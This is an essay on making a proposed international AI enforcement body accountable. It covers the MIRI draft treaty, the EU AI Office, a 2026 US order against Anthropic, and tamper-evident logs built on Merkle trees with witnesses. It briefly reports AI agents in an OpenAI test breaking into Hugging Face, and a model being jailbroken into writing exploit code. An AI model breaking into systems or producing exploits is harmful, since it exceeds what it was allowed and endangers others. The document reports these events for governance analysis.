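# Holding an international AI enforcement body to account: public logs, limits on secrecy and independent technical review

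## What an international AI enforcement body would do, and who would check it

An international AI enforcement body would be an organisation that states create by treaty, with power to inspect, order, restrict or sanction AI activity. No such body exists. The people who have drafted plans for one mostly fear that companies or governments will build AI systems that nobody can control, so they propose strong powers. Under their plans, inspectors could enter data centres, and officials could refuse or stop a large training run, the long computation in which an AI model learns from data. A governing council could call for sanctions against a state, or recommend that other states use force.

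A body like this would sometimes be wrong. A faulty reading could stop a lawful project for weeks, and a bad judgement about a suspected secret laboratory could start a war. Its members might also deliberately use it against a rival. Any treaty that creates it therefore needs a way for outsiders to find out what it did and whether it had good reason.

An enforcement action is any step the body takes that burdens a state, company or person, from a demand for information to a call for sanctions or force. A trigger is a rule or detector that starts an inquiry or enforcement action when a condition is met, and the threshold is the value at which that happens. For example, a meter might raise an alarm whenever a data hall draws more than 0.9 megawatts. The meter and its rule are the trigger, and 0.9 megawatts is the threshold.

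### Where things stand in late 2026

Calls for international control grew louder in September 2026, two months after AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 21 September the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a declaration published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models pass certain levels of capability. The declaration contains nothing about orders, penalties or force, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

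President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI the next day, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council and asked for cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Aguirre wants much tougher rules than the declaration offers, including licensing and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, but he addressed those demands to each country separately. An international body with the power to punish anyone is still only a proposal.

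The closest existing body to an international AI enforcer is the European AI Office, part of the European Commission. It alone enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, as Marcelin (2026) explained in *Enforcement of the AI Act*; a scientific panel chosen by the Commission advises it. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. The Office can also require a provider to withdraw a model from the market, as Gao (2026) noted in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Its remit overlaps with the concerns behind the treaty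 proposals, because providers of the most advanced models must take measures against loss of human control, among other risks, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

The Office has started cautiously. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, a Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the Office intends a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The Office is also small, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A report by the group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's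 *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, judged the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Gao reported that after the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

The Office shows that an enforcer above national level can hold real powers over AI companies. It is a less useful example for the harder problem of enforcing rules on governments, because its sanctions apply only to firms that offer models in one market. The treaty proposals would cover governments, and some would allow military force as a last resort.

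### The MIRI draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, has drafted a possible treaty to achieve this. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The drafters describe themselves as "not policymakers" and their numbers as guesses. The draft is still useful because it sets out each power article by article, so readers can ask who checks each one.

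The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) with three organs. The Conference of the Parties includes every member state, each with one vote. It meets at least once a year, sets overall policy, oversees the budget and elects most of the Executive Council. The council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others elected for two years. It approves the most important inspections, appoints the Director-General and oversees the staff. The Director-General runs the Technical Secretariat, which handles the day-to-day work of tracking chips, verifying how operators use them and policing restricted research.

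The main rule limits the size of training runs, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps of a computation). States must ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ is lawful, but the state must report it in advance and hand over the training code. The run counts as approved if the agency does not answer within 30 days, though the agency can extend that period. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train freely. (MIRI also calls these limits "thresholds"; they are distinct from the threshold of a trigger, which is a setting on a detector.) The ban would immediately cover training runs as large as those behind some existing open models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's November 2025 version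 of the plan, estimates that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

To enforce the limits, the agency must know where the chips are. Any group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, must be in a facility that the state has declared. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and would need roughly two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the drafters can leave smaller groups unmonitored. Inside declared facilities, the agency verifies chip use continuously. It may post inspectors, install cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun declared workloads to check whether the operator described them truthfully. The agency alone decides whether its methods give enough assurance, and if it decides they cannot, the operator must switch the chips off.

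The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites elsewhere. A state can request one, or the agency's own analysis can prompt one, and a majority of the Executive Council must approve. The host then has 24 hours to grant access. However, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari draw on a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties to argue that states tend not to invoke formal challenge inspections when the suspect has a great-power patron. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation, but they leave the calibration of those triggers to future work. Automatic triggers are a sensible response to the patronage problem, but they make the detector's error rate a political matter, because no accusing government is answerable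 for a false alarm.

The agency can also order a pause to a training run, or to a whole class of runs, if monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until the agency considers the runs safe. A state that discovers a run over the legal limit must report and halt it, and needs the agency's approval to resume. Once the Executive Council determines that a state has violated the treaty, the Council can impose extra monitoring or restrictions, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

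Protective Actions are measures taken by states, such as cyber operations to sabotage AI development, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. They can target a state that never joined the treaty. They must be necessary, proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort. They must also rest on "credible evidence" that someone is working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules. A state can act without a Council vote, and the other parties promise in advance not to retaliate. If the agency recommends a Protective Action, its recommendation counts as an enforcement action, but the state that carries out the Protective Action is responsible for it.

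A clause in the definitions makes the evidence requirement weaker than it looks. The parties "shall" assume that a project aims at superintelligence if it exceeds the training limits without the agency's authorisation. On this reading, a measurement of computing volume could establish both the breach and the forbidden purpose, so a wrong measurement could lead to a false finding on both.

### The November 2025 version

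Scher and colleagues kept most of these powers and changed who holds them.

| | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 states, ten of them elected | The United States and China at first; others may join |
| How it decides | By majority on most matters | By consensus, so each member has a veto |
| Assembly of all parties | Conference of the Parties | None |
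| Technical arm | Technical Secretariat of the ISIA | Coalition Technical Body |
| Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The agency's silence for 30 days means approval | US and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing |
| Who reviews Protective Actions | The council, which reports to the Conference | The council |

The later design resembles the bilateral Cold War treaties, in which the two sides mostly inspected each other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. In the later design, the United States and China each run a separate verification effort, and the Coalition Technical Body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both. Either power could check the body's conclusions against the raw data, and each has a motive to expose a finding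 slanted in the other's favour.

That protection covers only two states, the United States and China. A company in a third country whose run the inspectors had wrongly blocked would depend on one of them to take up its case. Scher and colleagues also require consensus for all "proactive" council decisions without defining the word. If a finding of misconduct counts as proactive, the United States could veto a finding against itself.

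### The checks in the draft, and what they leave open

The 15-member version places three checks on its strongest powers. A state that takes a Protective Action must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and must commit to stopping once those conditions hold. It must do so at the start "or as soon as security permits". The Executive Council then reviews every Protective Action and reports to the Conference. If delay would be dangerous, the Director-General may immediately change the training limits, the size of chip clusters subject to monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

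Each of these three checks has a weakness. The draft sets no deadline for the public statement and doesn't say who decides whether security still prevents it. The statement also covers only what states do, so the agency can issue a pause order without publishing anything. The 30-day rule is the strongest of the three because it has a fixed time limit. But a quorum is ten members, and decisions take a majority of those present and voting, so six states could make an emergency change permanent. The draft also doesn't stop a Director-General from reissuing a change that has lapsed. A pause order has no time limit, and although states can appeal against slow approval of a run, the draft provides no appeal against a pause.

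The Council's review is the weakest check. The same 15 states approve challenge inspections, determine that a violation has occurred and recommend force. Afterwards they judge whether the force was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If they had recommended the strike, a negative finding would fault their own decision, and no rule stops the state that carried it out from voting. The Conference could be a counterweight, but it considers compliance matters that the Council reports to it. The draft names no outside auditor, and its only auditors belong to the agency, which would place them inside research organisations it considers high-risk.

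MIRI's drafters could fairly reply that they left most detail to annexes and did think about abuse. Scher and colleagues explain that the council must review Protective Actions so that states do not misuse the article. The drafters also set deadlines in hours and days in the hope that states will wait for a ruling before they act alone, and an outside auditor with a veto would work against that. But an auditor who examines the evidence afterwards would delay the agency little, and the drafts give no reason for leaving one out.

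### Three questions for any such body

Accountability can mean many things, and for an organisation like this a narrow definition is more useful than a grand one. The body is accountable for an enforcement action to the extent that the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Did it keep a true record of what it did and why?
2. Can someone independent of it see that record?
3. Can that person's finding change anything?

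Failure on one question can undermine success on the others. An excellent archive protects nobody if only the agency can open it, and an auditor with full access to a doctored archive may do harm by certifying it.

Public logs, limits on secrecy and independent technical review could each help hold an international AI enforcement body to account. A public log is a published list of enforcement actions. The body can add entries, but nobody can remove or alter one without detection. The log can therefore expose later tampering, but it cannot guarantee that an entry was honest when an official wrote it. Limits on secrecy restrict what the body may withhold and for how long.

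The third mechanism is independent technical review. An audit board of rotating outside members would examine the enforcement body's records, triggers and decisions, including those not yet public. Every quarter it would also review how often the triggers miss real violations and how often they flag compliant sites. This answers the second question better than publication alone can. It answers the third only if the treaty attaches consequences to the board's findings, such as a duty to reconsider an order or reset a threshold. The 15-member draft provides for neither a log of the agency's actions nor an audit board.

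### An invented case: the mistaken pause order

This case and all its numbers are invented. An operator declares a training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is lawful under MIRI's limits but subject to monitoring. The run uses 512 H100 chips in one hall of a declared data centre and should take about 17 days at 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed. The hall normally draws 0.7 megawatts. The enforcement body meters the power supply, with a trigger that fires when the draw stays above 0.9 megawatts for three days.

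- **Day 5.** The draw rises to 0.95 megawatts and stays there.
- **Day 8.** The trigger fires, and the body demands the operator's workload records.
- **Day 10.** Inspectors arrive. They find the declared run in order but cannot account for the extra 0.25 megawatts, which would power about 180 more chips. They suspect undeclared hardware elsewhere in the building.
- **Day 11.** The body orders the operator to pause the run.
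- **Day 32.** An engineer traces the extra power to a faulty valve that had kept the back-up cooling units running. There were no hidden chips, and the run had never exceeded its declared size. The body lifts the order, three weeks after it imposed it.

The demand for records, the inspection and the pause order are three separate enforcement actions, and only the pause order was plainly a mistake. The trigger worked as designed, and the inspectors reported a real discrepancy. Somebody then decided that an unexplained quarter of a megawatt justified stopping the run. An outsider would want to know who made that decision, what evidence they had and whether anyone had suggested checking the cooling system.

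The pause power in MIRI's draft depends on worrisome capabilities or behaviour, so a closer basis for this order would be the rule that operators must switch chips off when verification falls short. The draft's confidentiality clause would also apply. Under it, the agency shares information about a declared training run only if it determines that the run violated the treaty. The Director-General may disclose more, but only where that seems necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. This run violated nothing, so the agency would have no duty to tell other states or the public that it had stopped the run in error.

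## Deciding what must be recorded for each action

In the invented case, an operator lost three weeks to a faulty valve and the enforcement body had no duty to tell anyone. A public log would help only if the treaty specified in advance which events the body must record and what each entry must contain. If the body could decide case by case what to record, it would have a motive to leave out its mistakes.

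### Where to draw the line

A workable rule is to log any event that changes the position of someone outside the body, or that closes a matter that might have changed it. That covers every enforcement action, every firing of a trigger and every decision to drop a case. Drafts, calculations and staff arguments stay in the case file, which the audit board can open. Officials who expect their doubts to be published will probably stop writing them down, and a later reviewer needs those doubts more than almost anything else in the file.

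Informal requests are harder to classify. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners instead of the public, because the US government had asked it to. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the request was voluntary in name only, since the government had forced two Anthropic models offline two weeks earlier. OpenAI's real reasons are hard to know from outside. A request from an agency with the power to compel is a burden even if made by telephone, so an enforcement body should log it. Otherwise officials could keep orders out of the log by never writing them down.

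The log should also record changes to the triggers and any exemptions. Raising a threshold or switching off a meter burdens nobody immediately, but it determines whom the body will later suspect. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council can, by a two-thirds vote, exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles from the training limits, and a developer without an exemption would want to know who had one.

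### From the alarm to the lifting of the measure

A full case begins with an alarm, moves through an inquiry, an inspection, an order and perhaps a sanction, and ends when the measure is lifted. The body will look better the later in this process logging starts.

As an invented example, suppose the triggers fire 400 times in one year. Officials open 60 inquiries, carry out 12 inspections and issue three orders, two of which concern real violations. If the log starts with orders, readers see that the body was right two times out of three. If it starts with inquiries, they also see that officials demanded information in 58 inquiries that led to no confirmed violation. Only if it starts with each firing of a trigger can they see that the triggers fired 200 times for each confirmed violation.

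Leaving any stage out of the log would also hide a particular kind of abuse. Without entries for inquiries, the body could wear down a company with repeated demands and never inspect it. Inspectors' findings need their own entry, made before anyone decides on an order, because an official who writes up the evidence afterwards knows what it has to justify. A log that started only at sanctions would miss the pause order in the invented case, because that case never reached sanctions. Without an entry for when a measure is lifted, outsiders could not tell a three-week pause from a permanent one, or find out that the suspicion had been wrong.

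### Decisions not to act

Most alarms will lead nowhere, but they should still be recorded because selective enforcement shows up only when the cases officials pursue are compared with those they let go. Suppose the 400 alarms are split evenly between two groups of states, with the same trigger in use in both. Officials open 50 inquiries in the first group and 10 in the second, and all three orders fall on the first. From the orders alone, the first group looks like the one that cheats. If the closed alarms are recorded too, readers can see that officials followed up 25 per cent of alarms in the first group and 5 per cent in the second. There may be an innocent explanation, such as older cooling equipment in the second group that keeps tripping the meters, but somebody would have to give it.

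A public list of actions gives only a hint of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, publishes the names it adds to its export blacklist. As of July 2026, it had added no names since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to research that S&P Global (2026) cited. Outsiders cannot tell from the list whether officials examined candidates and dropped them or did not look for any.

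Inaction can also have legal effect. MIRI's 30-day rule for approving training runs sets no limit on extensions. A favoured developer could get approval because the deadline passed without a response, while a rival waits through repeated extensions, and nobody would have signed a decision in either case. The log should automatically record every deadline that passes and every extension an official grants.

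An entry for a dismissed alarm could damage a company that did nothing wrong, though the body could withhold the company's name and still publish the state, the trigger and the reason for closing the case. The risk of helping violators evade detection is harder to address. A violator who sees the body close its alarm as "cooling fault" learns that the cover story worked. That is a good reason to delay parts of some entries, but not to omit the entries altogether. Violations that no trigger picks up would still go unrecorded.

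### The fields of an entry

Eleven fields seem enough for an outsider to reconstruct a decision. Here is how they might look for the invented pause order, with some more invented details and assuming the body has the powers that MIRI's draft would give it.

| Field | Entry for the pause order |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Case 0147, entry 4 |
| Time of decision and of effect | Decided day 11, 10:00; in effect day 11, 18:00 |
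| Legal basis | Duty to switch chips off when verification falls short |
| Trigger and version | Hall power meter, version 3: above 0.9 megawatts for three days |
| Evidence class | Instrument reading confirmed on site; innocent causes not excluded |
| Who authorised it | Head of chip-use verification |
| Addressee | The operator, with a copy to the host state |
| Duration | No end date |
| Conditions for lifting | Operator accounts for the extra 0.25 megawatts |
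| Route of appeal | None |
| Later outcome | See entry 5, day 32: lifted, no violation, faulty cooling valve |

The identifier links the entries of one case, which here are the alarm, the demand for records, the inspection, the order and its lifting. If numbers are assigned consecutively, a missing number also points to a missing entry. The two times show how much notice the addressee had, here eight hours. The addressee can contest a specific legal basis more readily than a general appeal to safety, which offers nothing definite to dispute.

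The version of the trigger matters because a flaw in a detector affects every case in which it was used. If engineers later discover that version 3 of the meter cannot distinguish chips from cooling units, anyone can list the orders that relied on that version. The evidence class shows how strong the evidence is without revealing it. In this example the official must choose between "innocent causes excluded" and "innocent causes not excluded". Any reader of the entry could have seen that only the second was true on day 11.

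The body could publish the name of the person who authorised the action or only that person's office. A name makes responsibility clearer but exposes the official to pressure from an angry government. Publishing the office and keeping the name in the case file is probably the better compromise. The body must also publish the addressee, at least eventually, because nobody can look for bias between states or companies without it.

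Recording a measure's duration and the conditions for lifting it stops a temporary measure from becoming permanent through neglect. The appeal field states where the addressee can appeal and by when. In this example, the duration is "no end date" and the route of appeal is "none", as they would be under MIRI's draft. Drafters would notice both gaps if they had to complete a sample entry before signing the treaty.

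The outcome is the only field that nobody can complete on the day of the action. In a log that allows additions but not changes, the body has to record it later as a new entry that refers back to the original. The body should also have a deadline for reporting the outcome, even if it can only report that the case is still open.

### What happened when platforms had to give reasons

The closest large experiment comes from social media. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires an online platform that removes a post or suspends an account to give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must contain much the same information as the fields above, including the restriction and its duration, the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation and the means of redress. Article 24(5) requires the platform to send the statement, without personal data and "without undue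 delay", to a public database run by the European Commission. The Commission opened this DSA Transparency Database in September 2023 for the largest platforms, and most others had to join in February 2024.

*The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) analysed all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. That is about 3.5 million a day, far more than any earlier law had produced.

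The content was much less impressive. Trujillo and colleagues compared the statements with the platforms' own transparency reports and found a considerable share of the data inconsistent, with X the worst. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2024), in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, studied 156 million statements from two months. One of the main reasons platforms gave was that the content fell outside the scope of their service, from which a reader learns very little. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. It is unclear how much of that gap comes from differences in moderation and how much from differences in reporting.

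In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal and colleagues (2024) put part of the blame on the database's design. After examining 131 million statements from November 2023, they concluded that the database had brought some gains but left platforms much discretion over what to disclose. Some fields were optional, so a platform could leave them blank and still comply with the format. The database also covers only restrictions, so it contains no statement for a post that a platform considered and left up. All three studies describe the early months, and the Commission has since revised the format, so some of these faults may now be less serious.

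Software can guarantee that an entry arrives quickly and in the right format, but not that the reason given is true or useful. A platform that files millions of statements has a strong incentive to choose the least revealing option the form accepts. An enforcement body would file hundreds or thousands of entries a year instead of billions, so it would have time to write careful reasons. But like a platform, it would be reporting on itself, so it would have the same incentive to be vague.

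Three remedies could help. The first is a fixed vocabulary for fields such as evidence class, so that readers can count and compare entries. The European database had fixed categories too, but much of what was filed went into a vague one. The list therefore needs to leave out catch-all categories, or to require a written explanation and automatic review whenever an official picks "other".

Second, the system should check each entry as it is made and refuse any with a blank field, an unknown trigger version or an order that took effect before anyone decided on it. The treaty could go further and make the log necessary to officials' work by providing that an order has no legal force until its entry is complete, with a few hours' grace in an emergency.

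These checks cannot catch a false entry that is filled in correctly, so the audit board also needs to compare a random sample of entries with the source files. The sample can be fairly small. If 5 per cent of entries were false, the chance that a random sample of 60 would contain no false entries would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. Finding none in a sample of 60 would therefore be decent evidence that fewer than 5 per cent of all entries are false. A sample that small could easily miss rare but serious lies, so the board should also check every entry that records a sanction or a call for force.

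### An order without a log: the United States, June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two advanced AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company, in a letter the government did not publish, to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, the letter gave no details of the national security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards.

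The department had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government does not publish these letters. A US official confirmed on 13 June that Commerce had sent this one, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Bloomberg published the letter's text on 16 June, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts.

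Even then, news outlets described the letter differently. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick "gave no basis" for why the restrictions were necessary. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that he acted because officials feared use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Both accounts can be right, because Lutnick named the type of risk that the regulation covers but, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes, did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Separate fields for legal basis and evidence class would have made that distinction clear.

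The other details became public gradually. On 26 June Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, in a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On 30 June he used a post on X to announce the end of the controls, as reported in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That day, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Access returned on 1 July.

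With these sources, an outsider can attempt the eleven fields.

| Field | What became public | When, and from whom |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Nothing | |
| Time of decision and of effect | Received 12 June at 5:21 pm, effective at once; time of decision unknown | 12 June, Anthropic |
| Legal basis | A section of the export control statute and one of the regulations | 16 June, letter published by Bloomberg |
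| Trigger and version | The Amazon report, on the company's account; no published standard | 30 June, Anthropic |
| Evidence class | Officials referred to their own risk evaluation | July, testimony in S&P Global |
| Who authorised it | Lutnick, with no interagency review | 16 June, the letter; July, testimony |
| Addressee | Anthropic | 12 June, Anthropic |
| Duration | "Until further notice" | 16 June, the letter |
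| Conditions for lifting | Three general commitments, known only once the controls had ended | 30 June, Lutnick's letter |
| Route of appeal | None stated in the letter that lifted the controls; a customer sued on 23 June | Lawyers' commentaries |
| Later outcome | Partly relaxed 26 June, withdrawn 30 June | Lutnick's letter and post |

Most of the table comes from the company that received the order and from journalists who obtained letters. A smaller company, or one more afraid of the government, might have said nothing. The rows on the trigger and the evidence are the weakest, though they matter most for judging whether the order was justified. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, and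 cited the government's own evaluation of the risk. Congress could have compared that answer with an entry dated 12 June, if one had existed.

The conditions for lifting the controls also lack detail. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. The specific terms remain undisclosed, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, and Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls but did not define when he would do so. Other developers therefore cannot tell what would satisfy the department if it acted against them.

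The episode also shows why decisions not to act belong in a log. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but four members of Congress had already asked the Commerce Department whether it had evaluated all models against the same standard, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out, because the Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February. If Commerce had examined rival models and found a relevant difference, a record of its decisions not to act against them would have been its best defence.

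Because publishing a jailbreak can help attackers, the government could reasonably withhold the technique and perhaps some of the evidence. That risk does not justify withholding the date, the legal basis, the duration or the way to appeal.

The standards for future cases are just as hard to see. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to advanced models before release. Officials finished it around the start of August, but it was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for Lawfare, listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. Without seeing the framework,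 outsiders cannot fill in the trigger field for any action taken under it.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government refused to release the key documents, despite an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government withheld all 30 records it had found, which totalled 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

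The refusal came with a Vaughn index, a list that US agencies produce in such lawsuits to describe each withheld record without revealing its contents. The index gave the public the document's title ("Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models"), its length (seven pages), its date (31 July) and the exemptions the government claims for it. Officials could evidently disclose this much while keeping the document itself secret, but they did so only after being sued, twelve weeks after the original request.

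## Building a public log that cannot be quietly rewritten

A good log entry is of little use if the body can edit it later. On day 11 of the invented case, the body logged that inspectors had not ruled out innocent causes. By day 32 that line was embarrassing, and in an ordinary database an official could have changed it in seconds. Engineers have known for years how to build a log that lets outsiders detect such a change, and web browsers already depend on one.

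### Hashes and the tree

The basic tool is a hash, a short value that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common algorithm, turns a single word or a whole archive into 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so anyone who keeps the 32 bytes can later check whether the file has changed.

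A Merkle tree combines the hashes of all the log's entries into a single value, so readers don't have to keep a hash for each entry. Suppose the log has eight entries and the pause order is the fourth. The computer hashes each entry, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until one value is left, called the root.

```
                  root
            /              \
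         h1234            h5678
        /     \          /     \
      h12     h34      h56     h78
      / \     / \      / \     / \
    h1  h2  h3  h4   h5  h6  h7  h8
```

Every entry affects the root. If an official rewrites the pause order, h4 changes, and so do h34, h1234 and the root.

The tree also lets the body prove that an entry is in the log without sending the whole log. This is called an inclusion proof. The company that received the pause order can calculate h4 from its copy, and the body sends it three more hashes: h3, h12 and h5678. The company combines h3 with h4 to get h34, h12 with h34 to get h1234, and h1234 with h5678 to get the root. If the result matches the published root, the order is in the log. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, used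 the same kind of tree to record the actions of AI agents and measured proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, at 10,000 entries.

A consistency proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's. Suppose the log had six entries yesterday, so its root was the hash of h1234 and h56. Today the body sends a reader h1234, h56 and h78. The reader combines the first two and checks the result against yesterday's root. The reader then combines h56 with h78, joins the result to h1234, and checks that against today's root. Both checks succeed only if the first six entries are the same as before and in the same order. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) sets out rules for logging website certificates under which a consistency proof for a log of a million entries never needs more than 21 hashes.

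Finally, the body signs a short summary that contains the time, the number of entries and the root. The signature prevents the body from later disowning the summary. Anyone who saved yesterday's summary can ask today for a consistency proof, which the body cannot produce if it has rewritten an old entry.

### Showing different logs to different readers

A dishonest body could evade these checks by keeping two versions of the log. It could show the company one that contains the pause order, and show other states and the press one that does not. Each version only ever grows, so it passes every check its own readers make. Two signed summaries with the same number of entries and different root hashes would prove the fraud, but only if somebody compared them.

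Witnesses make that comparison routine. A witness keeps the last summary it signed. When the body presents a new one, the witness checks the consistency proof and countersigns only if the new log extends the old one. Readers then reject any summary that lacks enough countersignatures. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a small public service built this way, in which the witnesses added less than a second of delay. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* points out that a witness does not judge the content of the entries. This is useful between rivals, because an institute in Beijing could countersign the log without endorsing its contents.

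Suppose each summary needs one American and one Chinese countersignature. The body would then have to persuade both witnesses to sign summaries of two incompatible logs to hide the pause order from Chinese readers while showing it to an American company. Either witness could embarrass the body, and probably the other government too, by publishing the conflicting summaries.

This works only if all readers rely on the same list of witnesses. If American readers trusted only American witnesses and Chinese readers only Chinese ones, the body could show each country a different log and no witness would see a conflict.

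### How many witnesses, and who should run them

If every witness must sign, any state can stop the log by switching off its witness. If only a few must sign, the body may find enough signatures for two versions. If there are N witnesses and each version needs k signatures, two versions need 2k signatures. An honest witness signs only one version, so at least 2k − N witnesses must cheat for both versions to be signed. The log stops if N − k + 1 witnesses refuse to sign.

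| Signatures required | Cheating witnesses needed to show two logs | Refusals needed to stop the log |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 of 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 of 7 | 7 | 1 |

Requiring signatures from three of ten witnesses is unsafe by itself, because the body can send one version of the log to three honest witnesses and another version to three others. Valsorda notes that under such a rule the people monitoring the log must regularly see signatures from at least eight of the ten. Any group of eight shares at least one member with any group of three.

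Requiring five of seven witnesses seems reasonable for a treaty, because two witnesses acting together could neither help the body deceive readers nor block the log. The treaty could allow at most two witnesses within reach of the United States and its close allies, at most two within reach of China, and put the rest elsewhere. Washington and Beijing could still stop the log by acting together, but if both wanted to abandon the treaty, no rule about witnesses would save it.

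The witness count should be the number of independent organisations, not the number of machines. Transparency.dev described a network of 15 witness devices held by custodians around the world, but one team at Google, TrustFabric, was responsible for all of them. By the arithmetic above, the 15 devices might count as a single witness.

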